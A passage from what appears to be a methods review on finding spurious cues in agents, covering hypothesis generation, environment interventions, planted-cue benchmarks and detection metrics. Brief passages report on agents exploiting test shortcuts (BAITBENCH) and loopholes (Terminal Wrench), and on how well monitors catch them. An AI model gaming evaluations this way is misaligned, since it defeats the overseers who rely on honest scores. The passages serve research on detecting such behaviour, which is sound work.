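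To test whether the behaviours helped, Yan and colleagues added ten of them to the instructions of an untrained agent. The agent played ten games with the added behaviours and ten without. The mean score was 43.65 ± 8.06 with them and 38.20 ± 2.24 without, and the paper reports t = 2.91 and p = 0.006.

Those test results don't fit ten games per condition. If the spreads are standard deviations, then

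t = (43.65 − 38.20) / √(8.06²/10 + 2.24²/10) ≈ 2.1,

with a p-value between about 0.05 and 0.07, depending on the version of the test. The reported values would fit 20 games per condition, which suggests that someone entered the total number of games for each group. If the spreads are standard errors, t is only about 0.65. The result is at best borderline.

Even a clear improvement wouldn't show which behaviour helped. The added instructions contained three example messages for each behaviour, so the agent may have benefited from the examples of competent play. The instructions also included anti-German strategy and calculated risk-taking, which match hypotheses from the summaries, although the paper attributes all ten behaviours to sparse features. A fairer control would give the agent equally long instructions with examples of behaviours that did not change during training.

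### AutoTraceGT's theories of success and failure

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoTraceGT, a system for analyzing success and failure in agent runs. It automates grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers label incidents, group the labels into categories and revise the categories as they read more. One language model gives short stretches of a run labels such as "persists without adjusting strategy" and quotes evidence. A second groups the labels from 30 runs into categories. A third merges the new categories into a running list, and the process stops when few new categories appear. Finally, the system turns the list into a theory of why runs fail.

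Lu and colleagues ran the method on about 2,000 trajectories from each of three sources. The theory for fixing software bugs is that successful agents reproduce the problem before editing the code. For web browsing, the theory is that they check the result before declaring the task complete. For customer service, it is that they establish the customer's identity, records and payment details before taking irreversible actions.

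To support the theories, they fitted a regression that predicts failure from whether each category, or linked pair of categories, appears in a run. Positive coefficients indicate an association with failure.

| Source | Behaviour | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Software bugs | Builds a minimal test that reproduces the bug | −1.82 |
| Software bugs | Uses a sweeping workaround | +4.10 |
| Web browsing | Clicks a visible control | −2.59 |
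| Web browsing | Clicks, then finishes without checking | +3.28 |
| Customer service | Acts after getting consent and reconciling records | −0.99 |
| Customer service | Finds a payment error late and hands over | +1.64 |

If this is a logistic regression, as the reported fit statistics suggest, a coefficient of 3.28 multiplies the odds of failure by about 27. The browsing result is the most informative because clicking is associated with success unless the agent skips the check. However, the regression doesn't compare attempts at the same task, so task difficulty may explain some of the results. For example, a bug that is easy to reproduce may also be easy to fix. Also, "finds a payment error late and hands over" nearly describes the failure itself.

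The categories are better validated. On three other sets of failed runs, they covered 74% to 91% of the failure types that experts had identified. Categories from a single reading by the same model covered 55% to 64%, so repeated revision seems to help. A language model decided which categories matched, and two people who checked 100 of its decisions agreed with it reasonably well. They also judged that all 17 categories with no match in the experts' lists described real behaviours, though three were not failures.

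Lu and colleagues then tested whether their categories could predict failure from the first half of a run. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one. With GPT-5 on the browsing tasks, their categories gave an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for categories from a simple prompt and 0.68 for asking the model directly. On the customer-service tasks, the simple prompt's categories did better than theirs with all four models.

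Grouping the first halves of the runs by embedding also predicted failure quite well. For software bugs, these clusters and AutoTraceGT's categories from GPT-5-mini both had an AUC of 0.77. The clusters may mostly reflect the kind of task, so good prediction doesn't show that a category describes a mistake by the agent.

### Why a useless sentence can score well

The hypothesis "the robot ends up at the door" only restates the outcome. Zhong and colleagues give a similar example, in which "achieves higher scores" is a valid difference between high-scoring and low-scoring essays but doesn't help in understanding the writing. Cutting each run before its outcome becomes apparent prevents the most obvious restatements. In a failed run, that point may come long before the end, since an agent can spend many steps repairing the wrong problem.

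A hypothesis can also describe something that makes the task difficult. "The agent works on a large program" may be true of failures more often than successes only because large programs are harder to repair. As with run length, the relation may even reverse when the analyst compares attempts at the same task.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) builds such comparisons into the sparse-feature method. It subtracts each group's average from both the features and the outcomes, then gives more weight to small groups. If each group is a task and an agent succeeds in two of eight attempts at one task, a success there becomes 0.75 and a failure −0.25, so a feature doesn't score higher just because it is common on easy tasks. In synthetic collections where the relevant group was rare, these changes raised the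 F1 score from 0.23 to 0.53.

This adjustment assumes that a feature's effect has the same direction in every group, which may not hold for a spurious cue. For example, heading for a lamp goes with success when the lamp is over the door and with failure when it isn't. Xu and colleagues' other method adds the product of each feature and group marker to the regression, so a feature can have a different weight in each group. In their tests, only this method recovered planted differences that changed direction between groups. It looks well suited to spurious cues, but the analyst has to supply the groups, and the robot's log doesn't record the lamp position needed to define them. The analyst might still find a useful stand-in by trying many recorded properties of the levels.

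The judge causes a different error if it can see the outcome. Suppose "the agent works carefully" is true of half the successes and half the failures, so its real score is zero. A judge who knows the outcome might be more generous to successful runs:

| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says yes when the sentence is true | 90% | 70% |
| Judge says yes when the sentence is false | 30% | 10% |
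| Judge says yes overall | 60% | 40% |

The sentence now has a score of 0.20, and collecting more runs would make this false difference look more certain. A judge who makes the same errors in both groups does less harm, because those errors shrink a real difference without creating one. Hiding the final reward isn't enough if the transcript still shows that all tests passed.

The proposer can be given the outcome as long as the judge is not. Lu and colleagues instruct their incident-labeling model not to label the final status, but their prompt for the model that groups the labels includes that status. This grouping prompt doesn't match their appendix, which says that outcomes were never visible to the coding models. However, their failure-prediction test used separate runs, cut in half, so the test outcomes did not leak into its predictions in this way.

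Vague hypotheses are harder to rule out. "The agent makes a mistake" fits nearly every long run, including most successful ones. "The robot plans its route well" scores fairly well in the example above, but a judge could interpret it in many ways. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a speaker describing Transluce's work notes that even people struggle to agree on what counts as sycophancy. Transluce has a tool that turns such descriptions into detailed rules for a judge. For example, "works carefully" could become "runs a test that fails before the first edit and passes after it". If two judges still often disagree about the same runs, the hypothesis isn't ready to test.

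### Comparing pairs from one task

An analyst can avoid many of these errors by comparing a successful run with a failed run of the same agent on the same task. The following procedure combines the methods above.

1. Keep only tasks with at least one success and one failure by the same version of the agent. Divide the tasks at random into a proposal half and a test half, and draw one success and one failure from each task.
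2. Cut both runs to the same number of early steps, and remove rewards, final test results and any closing message.
3. Give a language model several pairs from the proposal half, marked with their outcomes. A suitable prompt is: "These are the openings of two attempts at one task. The first attempt later succeeded and the second failed. Write five sentences that are true of one opening and false of the other. Describe what the agent did and what it was responding to. Do not mention the outcome, the difficulty of the task or the quality of the work."
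4. Merge sentences that mean the same thing, turn each into a rule with examples of what does and doesn't count, and fix the list.
5. Have a judge apply each rule to every run in the test half, one run at a time, in random order and without outcomes. A person should check a sample of the answers from both successes and failures.
6. For each sentence, count the tasks where it is true only of the success and those where it is true only of the failure. Test the difference, then correct for the number of sentences on the list.

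Suppose the test half contains 120 tasks, and the sentence is "the agent reproduces the bug before editing".

| | True of the failure | False of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| True of the success | 30 | 28 |
| False of the success | 12 | 50 |

The sentence is true of 58 successes and 42 failures, so V is 16/120, or 0.13. McNemar's test uses only the 28 and 12 tasks where the runs differ, and gives p ≈ 0.017. That would be significant if the list had only one sentence, but with ten, Holm's method would require the smallest p-value to be at most 0.005. With twice as many tasks and the same proportions, the p-value would be below 0.001. If there are several judges, the analyst should combine their answers into one per run before counting.

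Like other comparisons within a level, this procedure can't reveal the effect of the lamp's position. It could generate the hypothesis "the robot heads for the lamp" from levels where the lamp is displaced and the robot sometimes ignores it, but only a few levels are like this. In ordinary levels, the same hypothesis may be true more often of successful episodes than of failed ones.

A second search can pair runs from different levels with similar route lengths and layouts. "A lamp is over the door" could then appear as a difference between successes and failures. This comparison is weaker because the levels may differ in ways the analyst didn't match. The judge also needs a description of the whole level, since the robot's opening camera images may not show the door.

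## Testing a suspected cue by changing the environment

An attribution map, a cluster of failures or a high-scoring sentence can suggest that the parcel robot follows lamps. To test this, an experimenter has to change something and see how the robot responds. They can edit the images the robot receives, edit the level, choose the state in which a run starts, or replace the robot's actions with random ones. Each test gives the experimenter more control over the run than the one before, which rules out more alternative explanations but doesn't always show which cue the robot follows.

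### Editing the observation

The easiest test is to edit a recorded image without changing the environment itself. The experimenter takes the robot's camera image from step 12, moves the lamp from left to right, and compares the policy's action probabilities for the two versions. If the probability of turning left falls from 88% to 10%, the robot's choice at that step depends on the pixels that changed. Like the swap test on Lee's drone, this test doesn't require a simulator, so it is easy to repeat at thousands of steps.

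Moving the lamp in an image may produce a scene that no camera could record. The lamp's glow might still fall on the wall beside its old position, and the policy might react to this mismatch rather than to the lamp's new position. To check for this, the experimenter can move a crate by the same number of pixels, since a policy that reacts to any clumsy edit will react to that one too. If the policy has a memory, the experimenter also has to edit every earlier frame that shows the lamp. Even a real effect at one step may not matter, since the robot could turn the wrong way and correct itself two steps later.

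Editing every frame of a live run shows whether the effect lasts. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) did this for Pong in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the two are nearly always at the same height. They hid this paddle from the screen but left it active in the game. An agent that had scored highly then failed even to catch the ball, which was still visible. Greydanus and colleagues had suspected from their attribution maps that a Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent, and this test is much better evidence of such overfitting. However, a Pong screen with one paddle is an unfamiliar image, and that alone might have caused the failure.

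### Editing the level

When the experimenter edits the environment itself, the simulator redraws everything that depends on the change. If the experimenter moves a lamp, for example, its glow moves too. The effects of the change also accumulate over the whole episode, so the experimenter can measure return as well as single actions.

In the other Pong test, the opponent's paddle stays visible but stands still from when the ball starts moving towards the agent until the agent returns it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They can't rewrite the game's code, so they edit the console's memory while the game runs, overwriting the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. Agents did worse in this version too, although a player who watched the ball would have no trouble with it. Any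 single frame looks like ordinary Pong, so an unfamiliar image is a less likely explanation here. The agents' attribution maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so most viewers would have seen no sign of a problem in them.

Delfosse and colleagues also built agents that choose actions from named quantities, such as the distance between two objects. Removing the distances involving the opponent fixed the problem.

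Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun levels away from the right-hand end. An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so they calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even the agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than this baseline. The coin therefore seems to have influenced them somewhat, though far too little to make them pursue it reliably.

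After the coin was moved, there were still two possible explanations for where the agent went, because the end of a level is both the furthest point to the right and the location of a tall wall. The researchers couldn't move the wall away from the end, so they made it permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so it was moving right rather than seeking the wall. The value network, however, predicted the highest return just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. An experimenter who looked only at predicted values would have misidentified the cue that guided the agent's behaviour.

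An edit can also change the number of objects instead of their positions. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, even though half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

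### A paired test for the parcel robot

In a hypothetical test of the parcel robot, the experimenter generates 100 new levels and runs the robot twice in each, once with the lamp at the door and once with it moved to another wall. Everything else stays the same.

| | Succeeds with lamp moved | Fails with lamp moved |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with lamp at door | 21 | 76 |
| Fails with lamp at door | 1 | 2 |

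Moving the lamp lowers the success rate from 97% to 22%. The two runs ended differently in 77 levels. If the lamp's position made no difference, each of these levels would be equally likely to go either way, and McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 76 to 1:

p = 2 × (1 + 77) / 2⁷⁷ ≈ 10⁻²¹.

The size of the effect matters more than this tiny p-value. If b and c are the two counts of levels with different results and n is the number of levels, the standard error of the difference is

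SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(77 − 75²/100) / 100,

or 4.6 percentage points. The 95% interval for the 75-point drop therefore runs from about 66 to 84 points. Each level contributes only one pair, so this interval needs no correction for clustering.

Pairing doesn't make this estimate more precise, because the robot nearly always succeeds with the lamp at the door. It helps more when some levels are much harder than others. In either case, the experimenter can see on which levels the result changed and watch those runs.

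Moving any object might disturb the robot, so as a control, the experimenter next returns the lamp to the door and moves a crate equally far in the same 100 levels.

| | Succeeds with crate moved | Fails with crate moved |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with crate in place | 94 | 3 |
| Fails with crate in place | 2 | 1 |

The success rate falls by one point, with an interval from a 3-point rise to a 5-point drop. The five levels with different results also show roughly how much two runs differ by chance. ProbeAgent's sibling tasks, which kept a suspected trigger and changed other details, had no such control.

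The crate doesn't control for the change in lighting. Moving the lamp leaves the door in the dark, so the robot might fail because it can no longer see where to go. The experimenter could keep the door equally bright with a second light hidden from the camera. They could also train another robot with lamps in random places and test it in the edited levels. If that robot finds the door, the edit hasn't made the task impossible, although it may have made it harder.

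The final step is to check where the robot went. In 70 of the 76 levels that changed from success to failure, it drove to within a metre of the moved lamp. When the lamp was at the door, it had come that close to the same spot in only 5 of those levels. Most of the failures therefore came from following the lamp. In the other six, the robot may have stopped or driven in circles, which would be a loss of ability rather than pursuit of a wrong goal.

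The robot also visited the lamp first in 15 of the 21 levels where it succeeded both times, but still reached the door in time. The success rates therefore understate its reliance on the lamp, much as accuracy understated the effect of the tags in *Spurious Tool Use*.

### Edits that make a game easier

If an agent does worse after an edit, the new level may simply be harder. Blüml and colleagues address this with edits that should make games easier or leave their difficulty unchanged. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games. One stops all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, and another removes the dangerous monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo. A third shifts the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels.

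Easier games can also give more points for random play, so they subtract a random agent's score before comparing:

change = [(M_edited − R_edited) − (M_original − R_original)] / |M_original − R_original|.

M is the agent's score and R is the random agent's. Suppose M falls from 1,000 to 640 while R rises from 100 to 190. M − R then falls from 900 to 450, a change of (450 − 900)/900 = −50%, whereas M alone falls by only 36%.

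To check that the edits hadn't made the games harder, the researchers asked about 130 people to play one game each. Participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the edited version for another 15. Scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the edit adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. Because everyone played the edited version last, practice may explain part of the improvement.

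The trained agents did much worse. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents that learn from pixels, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. Agents that use named objects and relations, like those of Delfosse and colleagues, lost less than 30% of their score in nine of the games.

These results don't fully support Blüml and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The researchers chose the 15 edits partly because most agents had done badly on them, so the counts don't measure how often agents fail on easier games in general. In a wider comparison covering 17 games, though, every type of agent still lost performance overall. A lower score shows only that the agent depended on something the edit changed. An agent that has learned to wait for a gap between moving cars may wait forever when the cars stand still, even though waiting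 was sensible in the original game. The Pong edit is stronger evidence of a shortcut because it broke one specific correlation and left the rest of the game almost unchanged.

### Predicting the failure from a readable policy

A policy that people can read may show an experimenter which edit to try. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, which uses reinforcement learning to train a decision tree. At each branch, the tree compares one input with a threshold, and each path ends in an action. After the researchers removed redundant branches, the trees had about 50 nodes on average.

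In DistShift, a small grid world, the agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal, and both were in the same places in every training episode. A decision tree trained there earned a return of 0.939, compared with 0.951 for a neural network, so its return gave no sign of a problem. But its branches showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava. It had no rules for getting around lava in a new place or reaching a goal elsewhere.

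This gave a specific prediction, which the researchers tested by placing the goal and the lava at random. The agent got stuck. Neural networks had the same problem, but nobody could have predicted it by reading their weights. When the researchers trained a new tree of the same kind on randomized levels, it learned to recognise the goal and solved them, which also answers the objection that the edited levels were too difficult for such a tree.

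Reading a tree fitted afterwards to copy a network is less reliable. On a pendulum swing-up task, the network scored −191 and a small tree copied from it scored −1,251, so the tree was clearly not doing what the network did. Training the tree directly avoids this mismatch but can reduce performance. SYMPOL, which trains the tree directly, scored −57 on a simulated moon landing, where the network scored 241. The tree's inputs must also be meaningful to a reader, such as the squares of a grid rather than the pixels of a camera image.

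### Which of several coinciding features an agent adopts

The lamp may not be the only feature that marks the robot's door. If the doors are also red and always at the end of a corridor, the experimenter has to separate these features to see which one the robot follows. Even an imperfect correlation can matter. When Langosco and colleagues placed a maze's goal at random within a region in the top right corner, the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

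Brown and Young provide the most systematic evidence on how agents choose between features. They trained 298 agents to reach objects with a certain colour and shape, some in one stage and some in two stages with different goals. They then placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, repeating this in 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs of objects.

The diagonal cross had the strongest influence of all the features. Shape usually outweighed colour, unlike in the maze used by Langosco and colleagues, who tested only one pair of objects. The difference suggests that the particular shape and colour matter, and that experimenters shouldn't rely on a general ranking of the two.

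The order of training also had an effect. Agents kept valuing features from the first stage even when the second stage no longer rewarded them. If the two goals had a feature in common, that feature became stronger and the agent learned less about the new one. Brown and Young describe this with a model in which training moves the value of the goal object to a target c:

w′ = w + [(c − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ.

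The list φ marks the goal's features, w holds what the agent has learned about each feature so far, and S describes how easily the network learns each one. If all features are equally easy to learn, the goal's features share the remaining gap to the target. In this invented example, c is 4.

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
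| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

After learning to reach a red cross, the agent already gives a red ring a value of 2. Training on the red ring adds only the missing 2, so red and ring gain 1 each. If the agent then has to choose between a cross and a ring of the same new colour, in the model it chooses the cross with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, although its latest training rewarded rings.

An experimenter should therefore also test the parcel robot on cues from its earlier training. Suppose the robot first learned to find red doors and only later trained in buildings with lamps over red doors. The model predicts that it will rely more on red and less on lamps than a robot trained only in the later buildings.

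The model predicted two-stage agents well even when Brown and Young fitted it only to one-stage agents. But a version that ignored the order of the stages predicted them nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. All the agents used the same network design, and each came from a single training run.

### Setting the initial state

Moving one lamp tests only one suspected cue, but an experimenter who can randomize the whole starting state can test many features at once. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this randomization to find which features an expert might be responding to, so that an imitator can ignore the rest. Unlike de Haan and colleagues' search over masked policies, this method doesn't need a reward or answers from the expert about new situations.

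1. Start many expert runs from states drawn at random, with every possible state having some chance of appearing.
2. Turn the first image of each run into a short list of features, using a network trained to separate the factors in a scene.
3. For each feature, look for a variable in the starting state that is statistically related both to the feature and to one of the expert's first few actions.
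4. Hide the feature from the imitator if no such variable exists.

The method measures each relation with Hoeffding's D, a statistic that ranges from −0.5 to 1 and is above zero when two quantities depend on each other. The method uses one pair of values from each run, so the pairs are independent.

Nearly everything in the scene later in a run shares causes, because it follows from the same earlier states and actions. The first step has no such history, and choosing its state at random also removes any link that the level generator would have created.

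Pfrommer and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks with planted cues. In one, the imitator had to balance a pole on a cart, and a square in the corner of the image changed colour with the previous action. The network represented the scene with three features, and the method hid only the one for the square. In the other, a dot in the corner showed the last two commands to a jointed arm. In both tasks, policies trained with features hidden this way did much better than plain behavioural cloning. On the balancing task, they did almost as well as a policy for which the researchers had covered the cue by hand. They fell short of that standard on the arm task, probably because the network hadn't fully separated the cue from the rest of the scene.

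They prove that, with enough runs, the method almost never hides a feature that the expert uses. The proof assumes that the expert follows the same rule throughout a run and responds only to features that reflect the real state. But the method may keep many features that the expert ignores. For example, an experimenter might vary only the parcel robot's starting position and leave every lamp over its door. The starting position affects both where the lamp appears in the image and which way the expert turns, so the method keeps the lamp. If the experimenter randomizes the lamp's position independently of the door's, it has no relation to the expert's actions, and the method can hide the lamp.

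The same random starts can test a robot after training. If the lamp and the door start in unrelated places and the robot's first turns depend on where the lamp is, the robot is using the lamp. This test won't reveal a cue that appears only later in a run, such as a timer reaching 20 seconds, unless the experimenter can start the run with the timer at 20 seconds. Some random starts may also be physically impossible or unlike anything in training, which is the same problem that unnatural images have.

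### Randomizing the agent's actions

The agent's own behaviour creates many misleading correlations, and random actions break them. *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) uses random actions in a method called Interventional Boundary Discovery to look for the inputs that an agent can affect.

The method records 80 runs of 200 steps with smooth, wave-like actions, and another 80 in which every action is random. For each input, it calculates how much the value typically changes over h steps:

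Δ = (1/K) Σᵣ |o₍ᵣ₊₁₎ₕ − oᵣₕ|,

where K is the number of h-step intervals in the run. It does this for intervals of 1, 5 and 10 steps, since some actions take time to have an effect. A joint angle might change by 0.20 per step with smooth actions and 0.05 with random ones, because random pushes partly cancel out. A clock advances equally fast in both. The method compares the two sets of runs with a t-test, corrects for the three intervals and then for the number of inputs, and keeps the inputs that differ. The whole procedure takes 32,000 steps, and each run again supplies one independent value.

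Liu and colleagues added up to 100 irrelevant inputs to six simulated control tasks. Some of these inputs imitated the statistics of real ones, and others drifted steadily as the episode progressed. In a reaching task with 6 real inputs and 50 irrelevant ones, an agent that received all 56 had a return of 12. An agent that received only the inputs the method chose had a return of 929, about the same as one that received only the real inputs (925). Choosing the inputs that shared the most information with the agent's actions gave a return of 12.

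In 11 of 12 combinations of task and irrelevant inputs, the method matched an agent given exactly the real inputs. One of these matches means little, because both agents scored 6 on a hopping task that neither could do. Removing inputs isn't always necessary. On a walking task with 50 irrelevant inputs, the agent that received every input scored 902, while the agent that received only the inputs the method chose scored 792.

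Another experiment shows the advantage of intervening more directly. A hidden signal influenced the agent's actions and also drove 12 irrelevant inputs, so those inputs correlated with the actions without depending on them. When inputs were chosen by shared information, accuracy, measured by the F1 score, fell from 0.92 without the hidden signal to 0.40 with it. The new method scored 0.93 without the signal and 0.95 with it.

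However, an agent may need inputs that it can't affect. The parcel robot can't move the door, so an input giving the door's position on a map would fail the test, even though the robot needs it. The lamp's position would fail for the same reason, so the method couldn't tell the two apart. A reaching task can avoid this problem by giving the target's position relative to the arm, which changes whenever the arm moves.

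The test can also miss a spurious cue. In de Haan and colleagues' driving example, the brake light responds to the driver's actions more directly than anything else in view, so it would easily pass the test, even though relying on it makes the imitator fail. Randomizing actions is therefore useful for finding clocks, background motion and other inputs that change over an episode regardless of the actions taken, but it can't replace changing the suspected cue itself.

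### When a learned model generates the levels

All of these tests assume that the environment responds correctly to an edit. A hand-written simulator usually does, because its rules don't depend on which situations were common in the past. A model trained on recordings of the environment can pick up spurious correlations of its own.

*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Pong. A program used about 8,000 steps of human play to search for equations that describe how the game's memory changes. It correctly identified the variables for the ball's speed, but it also produced a rule that the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed. In the real game, the paddle moves up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below. The two rules agree almost all the time, and the search selected the simpler one.

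The real opponent and the learned one would behave differently in exactly the situations an experimenter wants to create. If someone moved the ball to the top of the screen without changing its speed, the real opponent would chase it, while the learned one would carry on as before. Dillies and colleagues propose correcting such errors by intervention, for instance by changing the ball's speed and checking whether this directly changes the paddle's movement.

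A level generator could make the same kind of mistake as their program, which models the rules of a game rather than generating levels. Suppose a network learns to draw levels from the robot's 500 originals, 475 of which have the lamp over the door. When the experimenter tries to move only the lamp, the network may move the door too. The robot would then reach the door by following the lamp, and pass the test. To prevent this, the experimenter should measure the positions of the lamp, the door and the walls in both versions of each level, and discard any pair in which something besides the lamp has moved. Repeating some of the pairs in the original simulator would show whether the robot behaves the same way there.

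## Checking whether a detection method works

Moving a suspected cue shows whether an agent follows it, but not how many other cues a detection method has missed. Counting those requires knowing every cue the agent follows, which nobody knows for an ordinary trained agent. Researchers can instead plant cues in an agent's training and check whether the method finds them.

### Building the test

Suppose a team wants to test a method that lists suspected cues from a parcel robot's log. The team trains 20 robots with a planted cue and 20 without one, each in a separate run. The planted cues should differ in strength, visibility and timing. For example, a lamp might stand over the door in 80% of one robot's levels and 99% of another's, while a third robot's cue is a faint tint on the floor. Some cues should appear early in an episode and others late, and some should be introduced only near the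 end of training.

The clean robots should see the same lamps and tints, but in random places. Otherwise, a method could score well by reporting every lamp.

The team then has to confirm that each robot adopted its cue. In the main experiment by Yang and colleagues, only three of the six tags, the ones that suggested web search, clearly changed the agent's choice of tools. If a benchmark counted all six as cues to find, a perfect detector would find only half of them.

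When testing a detection method, it is better to keep cues that a model has only partly adopted, and to report results separately for weak and strong adoption. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted visual signals that marked one class in a set of images. They then added the signal to images that lacked it and that the model assigned to other classes. The spurious score is the share of these images that switched to the marked class. They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal. These thresholds separate the two groups clearly, but a benchmark that required equally large changes in behaviour would exclude even Yang and colleagues' strongest tag, which had an effect of 39.2 percentage points.

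Finally, the analyst should receive the robots and logs in random order, without knowing which robots have planted cues. File names, level settings and scores can all reveal this. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents data-analysis tasks with a shortcut that raises the score on public test data but not on hidden data. Language-model judges decided which runs had exploited the shortcut, and those runs had much larger gaps between the two scores. But the judges had seen both scores, so, as Prasad and colleagues acknowledge, the gaps aren't independent evidence that the judges were right.

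### Recall, false alarms and precision

Recall is the share of adopted cues that the method finds. The false alarm rate is the share of clean robots for which it reports a cue. Precision at k is the share of its top k candidates that are real spurious cues.

Suppose the method finds 17 of the 20 planted cues and raises no alarms on the 20 clean robots. Its recall is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 95%. The test can't rule out false alarm rates up to 14%, because a method with a 14% rate would still have a 0.86²⁰, or about 5%, chance of raising no alarms on 20 clean robots.

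A 14% false alarm rate would be a serious problem if spurious cues were uncommon. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 robots rely on one. With 85% recall, the method would find 85 of them, but it would also flag 126 of the other 900, so only 40% of its alarms would be correct. To rule out a false alarm rate above 1%, the team would need to test about 300 clean robots and get no alarms.

The interval for recall assumes 20 independent results. Five robots trained with each of four cues would provide less evidence, because a method that misses a cue in one robot will probably miss it in the others. Average recall can also overstate how well the method finds natural cues. If the method finds all ten bright lamps but only seven of ten faint tints, its average recall is 85%. But if 80% of natural cues are faint, its expected recall on natural cues is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%.

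Precision is harder to measure because a candidate that nobody planted may still be a real cue. Suppose the method lists three candidates for each of the 20 robots with planted cues, and 17 of these 60 match the planted cue. Precision at 3 appears to be 28%, and it couldn't exceed 33% because each robot has only one planted cue. If the team then tests the other 43 candidates by changing the environment and confirms that ten are real cues, precision rises to 45%.

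When a detector gives each run a suspicion score, its recall should be reported at a fixed false alarm rate, because a good result on an overall measure such as AUC can hide many misses. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a language model scored runs in which agents had exploited a loophole, along with 2,352 legitimate runs. Removing the agents' written comments and leaving only actions and observations lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.92, but the share of exploits caught at a 5% false alarm rate fell from 82% to 44%. The 44% figure is more relevant to a robot, because its log contains no written reasoning.

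### Can people describe a slice correctly?

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether slice discovery helps people form correct hypotheses. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs, then took 20 slices from Domino and 20 from PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method. For comparison, they made 20 groups of randomly chosen misclassified photographs.

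Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 of these groups, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they looked at 20 photographs and described the kind of photograph the network did badly on. Three students described each group, for a total of 180 descriptions.

Johnson and colleagues then searched the dataset for up to 40 photographs matching each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a general sample of photographs of the same object. They found enough photographs to check 136 descriptions.

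| Group of photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random misclassified | 35% | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and the random groups was statistically significant. Students were right about a third of the time even with random groups of errors, so PlaneSpot's 49% is weaker evidence that it helps than it might seem without that comparison. The published standard errors of 7 to 8 points also seem to be calculated as if all the descriptions were independent. Three students described each group, so the differences are probably less certain than they look.

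Students were no more likely to describe coherent slices correctly. For the two slice discovery methods, descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods favour misclassified examples. A slice might contain 20 failures in corridors with red carpets, even though the robot succeeds in most such corridors. Similarly, experts in the Diplomacy study preferred the hypotheses that did worst in its test. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices, and all three disagreed for 30%.

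The same design would work for agents without planted cues. After an analyst describes a group of failures, the team generates new levels that fit the description and measures the agent's success rate in them. This tests whether the description is correct, but it can't measure recall, because nobody knows how many natural failures the method missed.

### Explanations when the cue is unknown

Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs. They then tested three kinds of explanation: attribution maps, scores for concepts that the user names in advance, and rankings of the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

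The maps could confirm a visible cue that the analyst already suspected. On hand X-rays with the tag, the spurious model's maps had an average similarity of between 0.65 and 0.81 to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, across the four mapping methods, where 1 means identical. But maps from the clean model, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an analyst could easily conclude that a clean model used the tag. None of the mapping methods reliably revealed the blurred background, and concept scores detected the tag and stripes only when the user thought to test for them.

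In a separate study, 200 people in two groups rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Only one group knew about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Clean model, told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
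| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Maps and concept scores made uninformed participants more doubtful about the spurious model, but their median rating was 3, which is neutral, so most of them did not reject it. The median fell to 2 only for people who knew about the possible signals and saw concept scores.

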